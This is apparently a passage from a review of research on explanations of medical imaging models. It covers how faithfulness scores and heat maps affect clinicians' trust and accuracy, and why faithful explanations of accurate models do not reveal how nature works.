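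In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when people are told how faithful an explanation is. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image models that were supposedly 97% accurate. One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Each image came with a heat map and a faithfulness score, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The models didn't exist, and the researchers had drawn the heat maps so that some marked the medically relevant area and others didn't.

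Trust ranged from −2 for "reject" to 2 for "recommend". These are the average differences for the X-rays:

| Change in the explanation | Effect on doctors' trust | Effect on students' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Map marks the relevant area, high faithfulness score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Map marks the relevant area, low faithfulness score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low score, map marks the relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
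| High instead of low score, map marks the wrong area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the first two effects on doctors were statistically significant. It makes sense to reject a model when a faithful map marks the wrong area, because the map reveals a real fault. The second row is more troubling, because doctors trusted the model more if the map marked the right part of the lung, even when the score indicated that the map carried almost no information about the model.

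Students behaved much the same way after learning to tell male from female butterflies, so the effect seems to come from knowing the subject, not from being a doctor. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant. The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit the larger number.

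Decisions matter as well as trust, and a doctor may make better ones with an unfaithful explanation. According to Hatherley and colleagues, a study by Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists working with a model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had heat maps. Experts with the maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

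Another study found little benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. The three conditions came one after another, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

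Even if the maps improved people's decisions, that wouldn't prove the maps were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. The highlights wouldn't describe how the system reached its answers, but they would be a useful warning of errors as long as no one mistook them for reasons.

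Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can make people rely too much on a model, and suggest having doctors make their own judgement first or wait thirty seconds before seeing the model's recommendation. This could reduce careless agreement, but it wouldn't help a careful doctor when an unfaithful map matches what the doctor already knows.

These experiments used rules or heat maps, so their results may not carry over to the paragraphs that vision-language models write. A fluent explanation of a scan might be more persuasive than a heat map, but it might also be easier to refute, because it makes specific claims that a radiologist can check against the scan.

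### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who takes it as an account of the world. In a later paper, Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train an accurate model, obtain a faithful explanation of it, and conclude that nature works as the explanation describes. They write f for the real phenomenon, h for the model and g for the explanation:

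f ← h ← g

Each arrow means "approximates". Reliability is how well h's outputs match f's, and faithfulness is how well g describes h. Neither measures how similar the inner workings of h and f are, so the conclusion doesn't follow even when both are high.

Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the output far more than swapping random patches did, so the maps had correctly shown that the networks used them. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.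 The maps displayed the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs, so people had to know where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look for to tell them apart.

In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease in all the available data. Perhaps sick patients always lie differently on the table. A model that responds to the disease and one that responds to the position would then give identical outputs, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in a healthy person's position would show which feature the model responds to, but researchers would have to arrange such a case or create it by editing an image. Either way, they would need knowledge of the disease that they can't get from the model.

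In the third case, the model gives the right output for every possible input and uses no misleading feature. It may still reach its outputs by steps that differ from those in nature, just as two programs can compute the same function in different ways. A faithful explanation would then describe the model's steps correctly, but a scientist would be wrong to assume that the same steps occur in nature.

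One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation of it has to mention them. Oh and Jin agree that this can work, but point out that the knowledge about causes then came from the model's designers, so the explanation only repeats what they already knew.

A model that people can read directly also has this problem. The three rules that Rudin prefers to COMPAS show exactly how a prediction follows from age and past crimes, but they don't explain why anyone commits another crime.

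Oh and Jin still allow explanations a role in science as a source of hypotheses, provided that other evidence supports them. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* similarly cautions that methods such as SHAP and LIME don't establish biological mechanisms by themselves. In the diabetes study, tissue measurements supplied some of that other evidence, supporting the claim that fat cells lie closer to the islets in people with diabetes. However, neither the model nor the measured distances can show whether those cells impair the islets.
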